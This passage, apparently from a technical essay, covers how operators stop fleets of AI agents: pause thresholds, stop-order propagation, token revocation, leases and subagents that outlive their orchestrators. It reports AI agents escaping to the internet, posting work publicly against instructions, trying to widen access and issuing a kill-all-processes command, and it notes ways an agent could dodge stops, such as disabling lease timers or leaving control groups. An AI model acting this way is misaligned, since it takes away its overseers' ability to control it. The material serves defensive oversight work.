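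In July, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED. Kahn notes that the September escape was the first OpenAI had reported since announcing its improved safeguards in August, and takes it as a sign that the safeguards were insufficient.

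### Stopping while still unsure

Someone who has to decide before the facts are clear is weighing two possible mistakes: letting a harmful run continue and stopping a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *h* the harm that a real incident does per hour, and *c* the hourly cost of a needless stop. The expected harm from continuing for an hour is *p* × *h*. The expected waste from stopping for an hour is (1 − *p*) × *c*, because the stop is needless only if the alert is false. The operator should therefore stop if

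*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Rearranging gives a threshold:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If a real incident would do $1,000,000 of harm an hour and a needless stop would cost $50,000 an hour, the operator should stop the agents when the probability that the incident is real exceeds 50,000 / 1,050,000, or about 4.8%. Stopping can therefore be the right decision even if the alert is very probably false. At that threshold, there are 20 needless stops for each justified one. If each stop lasts an hour, the needless ones cost $1,000,000 in lost work, the same as the harm that the justified stop prevents.

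The answer depends heavily on *h*. The table keeps *c* at $50,000.

| Hourly harm if the alert is real | Stop if the probability exceeds | Needless stops per justified stop at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 83% | 0.2 |
| $100,000 | 33% | 2 |
| $1,000,000 | 4.8% | 20 |
| $10,000,000 | 0.5% | 200 |

The people on duty probably won't know which row applies. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, after its package server was compromised and four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Anyone estimating the hourly harm when the evaluations resumed would have been thinking of a damaged internal server, not an attack on another company.

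The figure is hard to establish even afterwards. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the July attack, though its total spending is unknown. Spread over the three days of the attack, that comes to between $56,000 and $208,000 an hour, which would put the threshold between 19% and 47%. But this counts only one of OpenAI's own costs and leaves out the losses at Hugging Face, the delays to OpenAI's research and the consequences of a Senate investigation. An operator who used only the costs that are easy to count would have waited for much stronger evidence than the 4.8% threshold requires.

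In principle, the operator needs only the average harm across everything that might be happening, but this is hard to estimate because rare disasters can dominate it. A 1% chance that a real incident is doing $100 million of damage an hour adds $1 million an hour to *h*, and no record of past incidents is long enough to show whether the right figure is 1% or 0.1%. It is probably better to agree in advance on rough values of *h* for a few kinds of alert, such as crossing a security boundary or wasting computing time, than to ask the person on duty for an estimate.

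The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, but an agent can publish a password in one action, and stopping it afterward prevents little further damage. Because OpenAI's monitoring for API customers runs separately from the agent's work, an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. So *h* should include only the harm that a stop can still prevent. On September 20 that harm turned out to be small, since the agent was asking a chatbot questions and OpenAI judged the incident much less serious than earlier ones. Staff could not have been sure of this while the agent was asking how to widen its access.

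A needless stop can have a fixed cost as well as an hourly one. OpenAI offers API customers no general way to resume a conversation that its misalignment monitoring has stopped, so a false alarm may force them to restart the task. Suppose a stop lasts two hours and restarting costs another $200,000. With the original values, a needless stop costs $300,000 and a justified one prevents $2,000,000 of harm, which raises the threshold for stopping from 4.8% to 13%. An operator who can reliably pause and resume copies can act on weaker evidence.

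The probability is uncertain too, but staff can improve their estimate by investigating. It is unclear whether the run should continue while they do so, as the 30-minute rule allows. For an alert with a 20% chance of being real and the original values of *h* and *c*, the expected cost is $100,000 for leaving the run on for half an hour and $20,000 for pausing it for the same time. By the formula, it is better to pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense if pausing has a large fixed cost, if most alerts are far less likely to be real, or if investigators can learn something from watching the run that they could not learn from its logs.

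### Automatic stops and human confirmation

The events of September 20 are the best evidence for stopping automatically. The monitor detected the relevant fact within 15 minutes, and nearly all the remaining delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. A working automatic stop could have ended the run more than two hours earlier. But OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, and the mechanism failed, so an operator can't count on an automatic stop that nobody has tested.

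The best evidence for having a person confirm a stop is that alerts can have harmless causes. Many of the 1,000 or so moderate alerts that Ellis describes came from OpenAI's own tests, and a program that stopped every flagged session would have interrupted them. The OpenAI help page also tells users that a paused or ended chat does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. A person may know that a suspicious action was part of the assignment, which a monitor reading the session might miss.

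*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried a combination of the two after an earlier pause. OpenAI had given some staff access to an internal model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that the existing tests had not predicted. In one case, it posted results to a public code repository as well as to Slack, an internal chat service, despite instructions to use only Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

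OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that evaluates the whole session rather than each action separately. The monitor can pause a session on its own and alert the user, who reviews the session and can let it continue if the alert was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

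OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. The low rating seems generous, because the attempt deserves attention even though it failed, as failed attempts to leave a sandbox do.

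The blog thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions and are getting better at it. The objection applies equally to human confirmation and automatic stops, since both depend on the monitor detecting something first.

It is usually better to pause agents automatically and let a person decide whether to resume than to wait for a person to approve the pause. A mistaken pause wastes some work, but the harm from a real incident stops growing while the person decides. OpenAI's version leaves that decision to the user, which is a weakness. The user knows what they asked for, but they also want the task finished and see only their own sessions. In July, hundreds of agents took part in one attack, and a user looking at a single session could easily have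 missed the pattern. For an alert about a security boundary, someone outside the team that owns the work should have to approve the restart.

By November, OpenAI had made the stop automatic for the kind of event it had handled slowly in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work in OpenAI's offline training environments now stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is a good trigger for an automatic stop because a model in an offline environment has no legitimate reason to be on the internet, so few such alerts should be false. It is harder to automate the response to an alert about deception, since someone may have to read the whole session to tell whether the model was misleading its user or playing a part in a test.

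## How long a stop order takes to reach every copy

On September 20, most of OpenAI's delay came before anyone gave the stop order, but an order also takes time to work. The propagation delay is the time between issuing a stop order and its taking effect on a given copy. This delay varies between copies, so an operator needs to know both the average, which determines how much the copies do before they stop, and the maximum, which determines when the operator can expect the last copy to have stopped.

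### The parts of the delay

Suppose an operator pauses a fleet by setting a flag that every harness reads. The delay has up to four parts:

1. Publishing the order. The operator's change goes to a central store, which sends it on to servers in other regions.
2. Expiry of caches and access tokens. Servers close to the copies save the flag's value for a fixed period to spare the central store, and they hand out the old value until that period ends. If the order works by withdrawing access instead, a token issued earlier may stay valid until it expires.
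3. Waiting for the next check. The harness reads the flag at intervals, so the new value has no effect until the next reading.
4. Finishing the current step. A flag gives only a soft stop, so a running tool finishes first.

*The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, gives illustrative figures for how long a stop flag typically takes to reach a harness. Copying the change between regions takes 1 to 3 seconds, caches can add as much as 30 or 60 seconds, and the harness usually reads the flag only every 60 seconds. In the worst case, the harness first sees the flag about two minutes after the operator sets it. This delay is the unplanned sum of defaults that are each sensible for switching on a new feature, which is what companies mostly use these flags for.

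The post recommends that the instructions for the person on duty include the expected delay and how long to wait before trying a stronger stop. This takes almost no effort and seems well worth doing, since someone who doesn't know whether 45 seconds is normal can't tell a slow stop from a failed one.

The current step is the least predictable part, since it can last anything from milliseconds to an hour.

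### Push, polling and a check before every call

A copy can receive a stop order in three ways. With polling, the harness checks the flag at fixed intervals. With push, the control plane (the part of a system that determines what the working parts run) keeps a connection open to each copy and sends the order over it. In the third, the harness or a gateway requests permission before every tool call.

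The table compares them for 5,000 copies that each make 0.1 tool calls a second, or 500 a second in all.

| Method | Average wait once the order is published | Requests per second in normal running | If a copy loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling every 40 seconds | 20 seconds | 125 | It keeps the last value it read |
| Push | Up to a few seconds | None, but 5,000 open connections | It never gets the order |
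| Check before every call | Until the next call, which the check blocks | 500 | The call fails or goes ahead unchecked, depending on the design |

Push can be fast even on a large network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a system that sends a customer's new security rule to 90% of the company's servers, in hundreds of cities, within seconds. But the remaining 10% are a problem for a stop order. A copy whose connection has dropped won't detect that it missed the order, so a careful operator would combine push with slower polling.

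Checking every call blocks all calls once the gateway has the stop order, but it also makes every call depend on the checker. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety-filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the service lost capacity, which increased error rates for Gemini API customers for almost two hours.

### How many calls get through

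A stray call, as used here, is a tool call that a copy starts after the operator has issued the stop order. If *N* copies each make *r* calls a second and the average delay is *D* seconds, the expected number of stray calls is

*N* × *r* × *D*

Stopping times affect the total number of stray calls only through their average. If every copy stops after 40 seconds, the fleet makes as many stray calls as it would if half the copies stopped immediately and half stopped after 80 seconds.

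Suppose a flag takes 5 seconds to publish, a cache holds values for 30 seconds, and a harness polls every 40 seconds. On average, an order arrives halfway through the cache's period and halfway through the polling interval, so the average delay is 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 seconds. This excludes the time to finish the current step, because that call began before the order, and calls already sent are a separate problem.

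| How the order takes effect | Average delay | Stray calls from 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway checks every call | 1 second | 500 |
| Each harness polls a flag through a cache | 40 seconds | 20,000 |
| Hour-long tokens expire, with no way to revoke them | 30 minutes | 900,000 |

The tokens have 30 minutes left on average because the copies obtained them at different times over the past hour. The last row also assumes that the operator has blocked renewal. Otherwise the copies get new tokens and keep making calls indefinitely.

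Most of these calls would come from copies that were working properly, since only 40 of the 5,000 copies in the fleet described earlier were misbehaving. At the same rate, those 40 would make 4 stray calls with the gateway, 160 with the flag and 7,200 with the tokens. An agent sending payments could do serious damage with 4 calls, while 160 calls from an agent filling a spreadsheet with wrong figures would be a nuisance.

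An operator can also use the formula to decide what to improve first. Removing the cache saves 15 seconds and prevents 7,500 calls. Polling every 10 seconds instead of every 40 has the same benefit but raises polling traffic from 125 to 500 requests a second.

### Tokens and permissions that outlast the order

The case with 900,000 calls follows from a common way of building access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), an internet standard for cancelling tokens, describes two designs. In one, the token is self-contained, so the server receiving it can verify it without contacting the server that issued it. This is quick and reliable, but cancelling the token at the issuer has no effect on the receiving server unless an extra channel connects the two. In the other, the token is only a reference, and the receiving server checks it with the issuer on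 every call. The issuer can then cancel it at once, though according to the standard some servers may receive the cancellation later than others.

A third option in the standard is to issue short-lived tokens that programs can renew, which limits the delay to the token's lifetime. Microsoft, whose tokens last an hour by default, tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now pushes urgent events, such as a disabled account, directly to services that support this. Tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours, so the delay is normally shorter but can be much longer if the push fails.

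This system covers agents less fully than people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, when a program acts under its own identity, pushed revocation applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its online services, and doesn't cover managed identities, whose credentials Azure manages.

Temporary credentials in Amazon's cloud, AWS, "cannot be revoked", according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS evaluates their permissions at every request, so an operator can make them useless by adding a rule that denies everything. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds this rule for one role (a set of permissions that programs can take on). The rule covers every session that began before the operator pressed the button or within about 30 seconds afterwards, because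 the rule takes time to spread.

Revoking current sessions does not affect sessions that begin later. That makes sense when the aim is to lock out a thief who has copied one credential, but a harness that automatically opens a new session could resume work after half a minute. To stop a copy, the operator also has to remove its permission to open new sessions.

The table applies the providers' stated delays to the same 500 calls a second, supposing that every call needs the withdrawn permission.

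| Change | Stated delay | Stray calls if every copy took that long |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: revoking a role's active sessions | About 30 seconds allowed for the rule to spread | 15,000 |
| Google Cloud: changing an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | 60,000 at 2 minutes, 210,000 at 7 |
| Microsoft: pushed revocation | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Up to 450,000 |
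| Google Cloud: changing a group's members | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | 1.8 million for each hour |
| Microsoft: changing a group or access policy | Up to a day | Up to 43 million |

Group changes are a convenient way to manage agents but a poor way to stop them. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* adds that removing a member from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding one. An operator who must use groups should therefore set up a group in advance with a policy that denies it all access, and add the agents to that group instead of removing them from the one that grants access. Microsoft advises administrators who need a group change to apply immediately to revoke the user's sessions as well.

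*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would simplify the first step by letting a security tool send an authorisation server a single request to revoke all of a user's existing tokens. An administrator would not have to find the tokens one by one, but a service that verifies self-contained tokens by itself would still need to be notified of the revocation.

### Why the last copy takes so long

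Some copies can still be running 80 seconds after a stop order is sent, even if the average delay is 40 seconds. Suppose the delays are independent and exponentially distributed, so that a copy still running is equally likely to stop in the next second no matter how long ago the order was sent. This model is reasonable when orders get lost at random and have to be resent.

Let the average delay be *m*. While all *N* copies are running, any of them may be the next to stop, and the first stop comes after *m*/*N* on average. The next takes *m*/(*N* − 1), because one fewer copy is left, and so on until a single copy remains, which takes *m* by itself. The expected time until all have stopped is the sum:

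*m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) ≈ *m* × (ln *N* + 0.58)

For 5,000 copies, ln *N* is about 8.52, so the last copy takes about 9.1 times the average. If the gateway averages 1 second, the last copy takes about 9 seconds, which hardly matters. With an average of 40 seconds, it takes about 364 seconds, or six minutes.

Half the copies stop within 28 seconds, and after about three minutes only 50 of the 5,000 are left. Those 50 take another three minutes to stop. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that every copy has stopped has to wait about 460 seconds. Doubling the fleet to 10,000 copies adds only 28 seconds to the expected time for all of them to stop.

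Polling has a much shorter tail because a copy that polls every 40 seconds can't wait longer than 40 seconds. The slowest of 5,000 copies therefore waits about twice the average instead of nine times. In the example with the flag, every working harness receives the order within 5 + 30 + 40 = 75 seconds. A fixed maximum is more useful than a low average if the operator has to know when the fleet has stopped.

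In practice, delays often aren't independent, because copies in the same cluster share machines, caches and software updates. For example, on February 12, 2026, a routine deployment at OpenAI removed configuration that some clusters needed to route requests (OpenAI, 2026). Those clusters served most of ChatGPT's traffic at the time, and successful conversation requests fell by about 35% in the first five minutes. The fault cleared as new instances with the right configuration replaced the old ones, but one cluster updated more slowly than the rest. OpenAI moved traffic away from it to speed up the recovery, which was complete after 20 minutes.

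One slow cluster can cause most of the stray calls in a stop. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 copies run in a cluster that gets the order ten minutes after the others. The delay adds 30,000 stray calls to the 20,000 the whole fleet would have made without it. The operator can cut that cluster's network or refuse its model requests. Moving users elsewhere doesn't help, since the aim is to stop the work.

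The operator needs a separate count for each cluster to notice when a whole cluster has missed the stop order. If the display shows only that 90% of all copies have stopped, the operator can't tell whether the other 10% are slow copies scattered across clusters or a single cluster that never got the order.

### A fault that took seconds and a switch that took 40 minutes

On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud had a worldwide outage in which the fault spread much faster than the switch that ended it. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. Service Control runs separately in every region and reads its rules from a regional database, but Google copies those rules to all regions almost instantly.

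On May 29, Google had added a new quota check. It released the code region by region as a precaution, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of rule existed, and none did yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a new rule with blank fields went into the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

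Google had shipped the check with a "red button", a switch that turned off that part of the program. The response went as follows:

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers begin assessing the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They identify the cause and start putting the red button in place |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout is complete and regions begin to recover |
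| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The largest affected region, us-central1, recovers fully |

The often quoted 40 minutes includes about 25 minutes before the switch was ready and roughly 15 for the rollout. The team was experienced, responded fast and had a switch for exactly this part of the program, which makes the figure sobering for anyone planning to stop agents. If 5,000 copies kept making a combined 500 calls a second for the whole 40 minutes, they would make 1.2 million calls.

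Recovery was slow in us-central1 because the Service Control tasks all went to the same database at once as they restarted, and overloaded it. Google hadn't made them wait a random time before trying again. Engineers had to limit how many tasks could start and redirect some of the traffic to other databases.

The outage also disabled Google's status page, so customers got no official notice for about an hour. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. An operator whose stop button and fleet display run on the same services as the agents could lose both when it needs them.

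A stop order sent by the same fast route as the faulty rule can itself cause an outage. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare turned off an internal testing tool with the kill switch it normally uses to disable misbehaving rules. The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network by 08:48. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered an old bug. The resulting failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves (Cloudflare, 2025).

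Google and Cloudflare both decided to spread changes more slowly. Google promised to send out global data in stages, with enough time to detect problems. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects, and reverses them automatically if something breaks.

Releasing ordinary changes in stages is plainly right, but a stop order sent the same way would arrive late. The best compromise is probably a separate fast route that carries only stop orders, each made up of a few fixed fields. A bug on that route could still halt healthy copies, which is a tolerable failure for most agents but the worst one for a company that delivers other people's websites.

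### Leases

A lease is permission to run that expires unless somebody renews it. The operator can stop a copy by no longer renewing its lease, so unlike every method so far, this one doesn't need a message to reach the copy.

The idea comes from work on shared files. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, wanted workstations to keep local copies of files without ever using an outdated one. They define a lease as a grant of certain rights over property for a fixed time. In their example, a workstation fetches a text-formatting program from a file server together with a 10-second lease. If the user runs the program again 5 seconds later, the workstation can use its local copy without checking with the server. After 10 seconds, it has to check first.

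While the lease lasts, the server does not change the file without the workstation's approval. Before installing a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server only has to wait for that lease to run out. After that, the missing workstation will not use the old version, so the server does not need its reply.

The same reasoning works for a fleet of agents:

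1. When a copy starts, a lease service gives its harness permission to run for 30 seconds.
2. The harness starts a timer and looks at it before each step.
3. Every 10 seconds, the harness asks for a renewal. If the service agrees, the 30 seconds start again.
4. To stop a set of copies, the operator tells the service to refuse their renewals.
5. A copy in contact with the service gets the refusal within 10 seconds and stops.
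6. A copy that has lost contact gets no reply, and stops when its timer runs out.

Leases depend on clocks. If the timer on the copy's machine runs slow, the copy carries on after the service regards its lease as over. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the holder's term by the time the lease takes to arrive and by an allowance for clock error. The copy loses a little working time, and the operator can rely on the full term as an upper limit. If *P* is the time needed to publish the order to the lease service, *L* the term and *S* the longest step that the harness can't interrupt, every copy with a working harness has stopped after at most

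*P* + *L* + *S*

If the stop order takes 2 seconds to publish, the lease lasts 30 seconds and a step takes up to 20 seconds, every copy stops within 52 seconds. This limit is the same for 5,000 copies as for one, and it includes copies the operator can't reach. If a step can last an hour, the lease alone does little to limit the delay, and a separate program has to end the running tool when the timer reaches zero.

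With a shorter lease, copies stop sooner but have to renew more often. The figures in the table are for copies that renew after a third of the lease term.

| Term | Renewals per second for 5,000 copies | Most stray calls if all copies lose contact when the order is issued | Failure of the lease service that stops no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,500 | 5,000 | Up to about 7 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 500 | 15,000 | Up to 20 seconds |
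| 5 minutes | 50 | 150,000 | Up to about 3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 4 | 1.8 million | Up to 40 minutes |

Copies can also wait to renew an expired lease until they are about to make a tool call. Gray and Cheriton's model then gives the number of messages per second as 2*NR*/(1 + *Rt*), where *N* is the number of lease holders, *R* is how often each holder uses its lease per second, and *t* is the usable term in seconds. In the file system they measured, each workstation opened or read files 0.864 times a second, and a 10-second lease cut traffic to about a tenth of what checking every time would produce. Agents act less often. At 0.1 calls a second, a 10-second lease only halves the traffic, and cutting it to a tenth takes a 90-second lease. Checking before every call is therefore a more reasonable alternative to leases for agents than it was for files.

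Gray and Cheriton suggest a method with less overhead for files that everyone uses. The server regularly broadcasts one renewal for a whole group of files. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast. An operator could similarly broadcast permission for each type of task and stop one type by leaving it out. The service wouldn't need a list of the copies, so this would also stop copies that the operator doesn't know about, provided that their harness enforces leases.

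That proviso is the main weakness. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but not Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily instead of going silent. An agent that has taken control of its own machine could switch off the timer. In that case, something beyond the agent's reach has to enforce the lease, such as a tool gateway that rejects calls without a current one. Short-lived access tokens work this way, because the service that receives the token enforces the expiry.

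### Stopping or carrying on without contact

Leases make the whole fleet depend on the lease service. If the service fails for longer than the lease term, all 5,000 copies halt, including those that were doing nothing wrong. In a one-hour failure, the fleet would lose almost 5,000 copy-hours of work, and it may be hard to restart afterward.

Amazon's outage of October 2025 gives an idea of the difficulty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes a management system that holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed a database, which became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. on October 19, and leases ran out over the next two and a half hours. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that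 attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they began limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system, which had all its leases back at 5:28, three hours after the database came back.

Customers' running machines were unaffected because an expired lease at AWS only prevents the server from taking new machines or changing the state of existing ones. Stopping a machine is a change of state, so by AWS's description, an order to stop a machine running an agent would have had to wait until the server got a new lease.

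The alternative is to let a copy keep running when it loses contact. Gray and Cheriton describe an early example, the Andrew file system. If its server could not reach a workstation, it still let others change a file the workstation was using, so the workstation might go on using old data. To limit this, workstations checked with the server every ten minutes. Gray and Cheriton thought a short lease would have worked better for Andrew.

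Cloudflare has since sorted its services by how they should behave when they get bad data or none. Where possible they "fail stale", using the last configuration that worked. Otherwise they "fail open", letting traffic through with reduced functions, or "fail close", refusing it. Google likewise decided after its outage that Service Control should fail open, so that a broken check no longer blocks customers' requests.

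Failing stale and failing open are good choices for web traffic, where nearly every request is legitimate and an outage is the main danger. With a stop order, the main danger is that a copy keeps running. If a copy that has lost contact fails stale, it keeps using the last configuration that worked, which allows it to run despite the order. A gateway that fails open lets a misbehaving agent through whenever it can't read the list of blocked agents.

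Suppose 500 of the 5,000 copies lose contact for an hour, just as the operator orders a stop. If they carry on, they make 180,000 stray calls, compared with at most 1,500 under 30-second leases. But if the control plane fails on an ordinary day, carrying on does no harm, while leases stop the whole fleet. If emergencies and losses of contact were unrelated, they would rarely coincide, and carrying on might be the better policy for most work.

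Responders sometimes cut networks on purpose. In July, OpenAI blocked outbound access for all workloads in its research environment. Such a cut can separate a harness from the control plane as well as from the internet. Once cut off, copies that are able to run without contact won't receive a later stop order and will continue whatever they can do locally. If the copies hold leases, they will stop within one lease term because they can't renew them.

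The length of a copy's lease should therefore depend on what the copy could do unsupervised. A copy that works on mathematics problems in a closed sandbox can safely run for an hour, and stopping it sooner would waste work for little benefit. A copy that can send payments, change other companies' systems or start further copies should have a lease of a minute or less. For copies between these extremes, a harness can let a copy whose lease has expired finish its local calculations but refuse every call that leaves the sandbox. The copy then loses little work if the lease service fails briefly, and can't do much harm if the outage is long.

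## Subagents and jobs that outlive the agent that started them

A stop order can reach every copy on the operator's list within seconds and still miss most of what is running, because agents start other agents and programs. An orchestrator is a copy that starts subagents to do parts of its task, and the subagents start background jobs such as test runs and web servers. These can all keep running after the orchestrator is stopped.

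Suppose 1,000 orchestrators have eight subagents each, and every subagent has started two background jobs. That makes 1,000 + 8,000 + 16,000 = 25,000 running agents and jobs, and the orchestrators are 4% of them. Suppose also that a quarter of the jobs run outside the agents' sandboxes, for instance on rented machines.

| Stop | Stopped | Still running | Share still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the orchestrators only | 1,000 | 24,000 | 96% |
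| Refusing every request to the model | 9,000 | 16,000 | 64% |
| Refusing requests and killing every sandbox | 21,000 | 4,000 | 16% |

Refusing model requests stops both orchestrators and subagents, but most of this fleet is ordinary programs, which don't need the model and keep running. An operator who overlooks one orchestrator overlooks 25 running things.

### Why they keep running

A subagent usually runs its own loop, so when the orchestrator ends, the subagent keeps following the instructions it already has. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, quotes a Stanford Law School blog post: "Killing the parent does not recall the children." Kelly argues that this normally happens when only the orchestrator contains the stopping logic.

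Whether subagents stop can also depend on how their parent agent ends. In OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, explicitly stopping a parent cancels its subagents, but they keep running if the parent finishes or times out, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. This is useful when a parent hands out long jobs and then finishes, but a parent that times out because it was stuck in a loop also leaves its subagents running.

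Background jobs can outlive the program that started them because Linux lets child processes keep running and gives them a new parent, usually the first process on the machine. According to Anthropic, a command in Claude Code can keep running after the subagent that started it has finished its turn, and the subagent is notified when the command ends. A forgotten job could therefore make a subagent that seemed idle start working again.

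A scheduled task is easy to miss because it may not be running when the operator gives the order to stop. Claude Code can repeat a task at intervals. Until a fix in May 2026, pressing Esc between two repetitions did not cancel the next one, according to release notes reposted by Matins (2026). In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a timer stops when its container does. Since November 6, Claude Code has told users this and offered them a loop that survives, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). This loop helps users, but the operator must also cancel it.

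A rented machine belongs to the cloud account that pays for it, so it keeps running until somebody shuts it down or a time limit expires. Work handed to another company's agent is harder to stop, because the operator has only sent a request and perhaps a credential, and the other company owns everything that is running.

Some harnesses also restart what an operator has killed. After OpenClaw's central process restarts, recently interrupted subagents resume from their saved conversations, even if a hard kill left no time to record the shutdown. An operator who kills that process in an emergency and starts it again to investigate may therefore restart the subagents too. Cancelling the subagents prevents this, so operators should do that before the kill if there is time. Claude Code has had a similar bug. Release notes titled *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* list a fix for background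 sessions that stalled, restarted and reran a turn the user had cancelled with Esc.

### What current harnesses do when the user interrupts

In Claude Code, pressing Esc stops the main agent's current response or tool call but not the session's background subagents. Stopping all of those requires pressing a different key combination twice within three seconds, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, as it stood in May 2026. Before February 2026, Claude Code silently ignored both Esc and Ctrl+C if background agents were running while the main agent was idle, according to AI Tools Aggregator's *Claude Code v2.1.49 Released* (2026).

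The difference between the two keys matters more now because Esc probably interrupts a smaller share of the work than it used to. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, subagents started from the main conversation have run in the background by default since version 2.1.198. In earlier versions, Claude chose between background and foreground based on the task.

Whether Claude can restart a stopped subagent depends on who stopped it. If the user stops a subagent with the stop key, Claude Code blocks any later message from Claude to that subagent and notifies Claude that the subagent was cancelled. If Claude stops the subagent with its own tool, a later message from Claude starts it again. Asking the main agent to stop its subagents is therefore less secure than stopping each one directly, which is a problem if the main agent is misbehaving.

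Other work can also survive an interruption. When a user sends an urgent message to a subagent that is waiting for a command, Claude Code moves the command to the background, where it keeps running. HexDocs' *ClaudeAgentSDK.InterruptReceipt*, which documents a version of Anthropic's toolkit for developers, describes a receipt that lists the queued messages that will still run after an interrupt unless the program cancels them first. Older versions send no list, and the program then shows an empty one, so an operator could easily conclude that no messages are left to run.

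A separate supervisor program runs Claude Code's background sessions, and they keep running after the user leaves them with `/exit`. To end one from inside, the user has to enter `/stop`. Anthropic says the screen that lists these sessions doesn't show their subagents in separate rows, so 100 rows could represent many more running copies.

The table compares these controls with those of three other harnesses. The details for Codex come from OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of June 2026, and the details for Devin, another coding agent, come from Devin's keyboard guide.

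| Harness | What the user does | Main agent | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Presses Esc | Current response or tool call stops | Background ones need a separate key combination |
| Claude Code | Leaves a background session | Carries on | Carry on |
| Codex | Asks Codex to stop a subagent | Carries on | The one named stops, if the model passes on the order |
| Devin | Presses Esc or Ctrl+C while the agent is working | Stops | The user can select one and cancel it with another key |
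| OpenClaw | Types `/stop` in the chat | Stops, and its queue empties | The whole active tree stops |
| OpenClaw | Sends the ordinary chat-abort command without naming a run | Stops | Carry on |

OpenClaw's `/stop` comes closest to what an operator needs. It reports how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. OpenClaw warns that acknowledging the request doesn't mean the cleanup is instantaneous. For some runs recovered after a restart, one of its narrower commands cancels the children only if the parent is still active and accepts the stop, so the children keep running if the parent is just finishing.

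Anthropic's agent teams, in which several full Claude Code sessions work together, are less settled. Anthropic lists shutdown behaviour among their known limitations.

These controls are all designed for one user at one screen. An operator with 1,000 orchestrators needs to run the same actions from a program and know which of them affect an orchestrator's whole tree of subagents.

### Stopping a tree on one machine

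The oldest way to stop a runaway program and its descendants on Unix-like systems is the process group. Each program belongs to a numbered group, its children start in the same group, and one signal to that number reaches every member. Pressing Ctrl+C in a terminal sends such a signal. But a program can move itself into a new group with a single call, and programs designed to run in the background often do so. Process groups are therefore useful for routine cleanup, but a signal to the group misses any program that has left it.

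A Linux control group is much harder to leave. The kernel arranges processes in a tree of groups, and a new process starts in its parent's group. It can't move elsewhere without permission to change the groups involved. Two control files then act on a group and everything beneath it:

- Writing "1" to `cgroup.freeze` suspends every process. The processes stay in memory but run no instructions, and the kernel reports when the whole group has frozen.
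- Writing "1" to `cgroup.kill` ends every process, including any that a member is creating at that moment.

Control groups can also limit memory, processor time and the number of processes. According to CS50's *cgroups*, a limit set higher in the tree applies to all groups below it, so a program can't escape its limit by starting child processes.

Killing the group is about the best way to stop an agent's commands in a sandbox, but it depends on the kernel and covers only one machine. An agent with administrator rights could move its processes out of the group. Even without those rights, it may be able to ask a service to start a program. For example, a container started through Docker is a child of Docker's own service, and a job given to the system's scheduler is a child of the scheduler. Neither has to be in the agent's group, so killing the group can leave both running.

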